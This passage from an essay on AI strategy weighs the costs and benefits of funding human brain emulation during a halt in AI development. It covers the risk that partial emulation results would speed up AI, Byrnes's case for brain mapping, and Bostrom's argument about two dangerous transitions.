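An early halt, by contrast, would raise the maximum gain. Suppose that people build the emulation without advanced AI, that this takes 20 years, and that $100 million brings it forward by a year. The maximum gain is then 12 ÷ (2.718 × 240), or about 1.8%, because no AI makes the earlier work obsolete. A one-year speedup is plausible, since on the critics' numbers $100 million equals one to five years of the field's present spending. But governments would have to maintain the halt for decades, which seems much less likely than the critics' 10%. The case for funding emulation early therefore depends mostly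 on an early and very long halt.

### Harm from partial results

The funding model assumes that the money does no harm. In 2026 the critic with the slow AGI forecast argued that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. A true human emulation could be extremely valuable, perhaps by improving its own intelligence and then preventing an AI disaster. But researchers would reach it through years of partial success, and AI developers could use the partial results long before anyone had emulated a person.

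Partial results might include an accurate model of how one neuron learns, a working copy of a small piece of cortex, or the tools for making such copies. Somebody else could take an emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it for profit. The resulting system might be powerful but have nothing like human values. Roughly, the critic thinks that solving all the problems of emulation would be wonderful, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would make matters worse. A project is much more likely to stop in that range than to solve them all.

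The critic rejects three ways around this. A method that copies a whole brain without any understanding of it can also copy the dangerous parts. A secret project would probably leak, because it would be so large and take so many years. Leaving out the brain's learning rules would produce a frozen emulation, which would be about as useful as the language models people already have.

One commenter thought the danger made no practical difference, because companies couldn't use the partial results if governments banned AI development, and would succeed without them if there were no ban. The critic replied that a ban on large training runs wouldn't stop people from developing new ideas on small computers. Partial emulations would supply such ideas, so they could help undermine the halt in AI development that makes emulation valuable.

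The funding model gives an estimate of how much of this would cancel the donation's benefit. Bringing the emulations forward by D months raises the chance that they arrive in time, and a higher monthly risk of collapse, h, lowers it. For small changes, the two effects cancel when h rises by a fraction D/T of its value. With D at 0.3 and T at 12, that is 2.5%. If the halt had an 8.3% chance of collapsing each month, an increase to about 8.5% would cancel the whole benefit.

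The critic allows exceptions. AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to use than the critic assumes, or a copy of the brain's electrical activity might be easy to make and useful even if it can't learn. Another group might discover the brain's learning algorithms first, leaving an emulation project with little dangerous knowledge to add. At least one company, Flourish, is trying to find those algorithms and has reportedly raised $500 million. The critic is also slightly sympathetic to the idea that mapping the brain's connections does more good than harm, provided the researchers don't try to work out how the brain learns.

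Byrnes has defended such mapping since 2023. He agrees that a project aimed at full human emulation would probably do harm, but thinks people should judge each piece of neuroscience by what it would reveal. In his view, the dangerous part is the fairly uniform learning algorithm that the cortex runs. A wiring map adds little to the thousands of existing studies of the cortex, because it shows what an animal has learned and not how it learns. Separate structures deep in the brain produce innate drives, including whatever makes people care about one another. These structures consist of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories characterise about ten a year, so at that rate the work would take centuries. A map of the connections would show researchers which groups to study first, and might help them design AI systems with better motives.

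The two therefore disagree mainly about strategy. Byrnes thinks a permanent halt is very unlikely, so he argues that researchers should accept a small risk of speeding up AI for a good chance of learning something about alignment. He also wants the mapping to start now, since even a basic human map might not be ready until 2040 or 2050. The critic would put delay first, and also doubts that funders can tell safe neuroscience from dangerous neuroscience, because people who thought they were trading a little AI progress for a lot of safety have often been wrong.

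The critics who built the funding model estimate that the harm would be tiny. They credit neuroscience with about 3% of AI progress and calculate that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Their estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days. The upper end allows for a 20% chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery that makes AI arrive five years earlier.

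An average speed-up of about a day doesn't rule out the harm the other critic fears, because a one in a thousand chance of bringing AI forward by three years also averages about a day. The estimate relies mostly on past AI research, which has borrowed little from neuroscience. The critic accepts that history but is warning about what would happen if emulation researchers got much closer to success than anyone has so far. Past experience is a reasonable guide to the effects of a grant for better microscopes, but a poor guide to those of a billion-dollar attempt to find out how the cortex learns.

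### Two transitions

Even if uploading succeeded completely, AI would still be dangerous. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a world that develops emulation first has to get through two dangerous transitions, one when emulations arrive and another when AI does. If AI comes first and goes well, it could help manage the arrival of emulations, so there would be only one dangerous transition.

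Bostrom saw several reasons why it might still be better to develop emulation first. People would understand the abilities of a copied human better than those of an unfamiliar AI, the copy might keep human motives, and the change might happen more slowly. Emulations could also make the later transition to AI safer, because fast minds would have more time to react as an AI improved. But the copies might inherit human motives imperfectly, and competition between large numbers of them could end badly. Research meant for emulation might also produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying a person, and which he considered especially risky.

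A small calculation shows how much the second transition would have to improve. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk of its own. To make the longer route equally safe, the later risk from AI, r, must satisfy

0.9 × (1 − r) = 0.7

which gives an r of about 22%. Emulations would have to remove more than a quarter of the danger from AI just to make up for the danger they brought. At five times human speed, they would have only a little extra time to react.

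Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was strongest for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI directly, was not too worried about neuromorphic AI or the second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway. Many people at MIRI would meet the first condition. The third has become much harder to meet since he wrote, because on most of the forecasts above, a funder would have to speed up emulation by ten years or more for it to arrive as early as AI.
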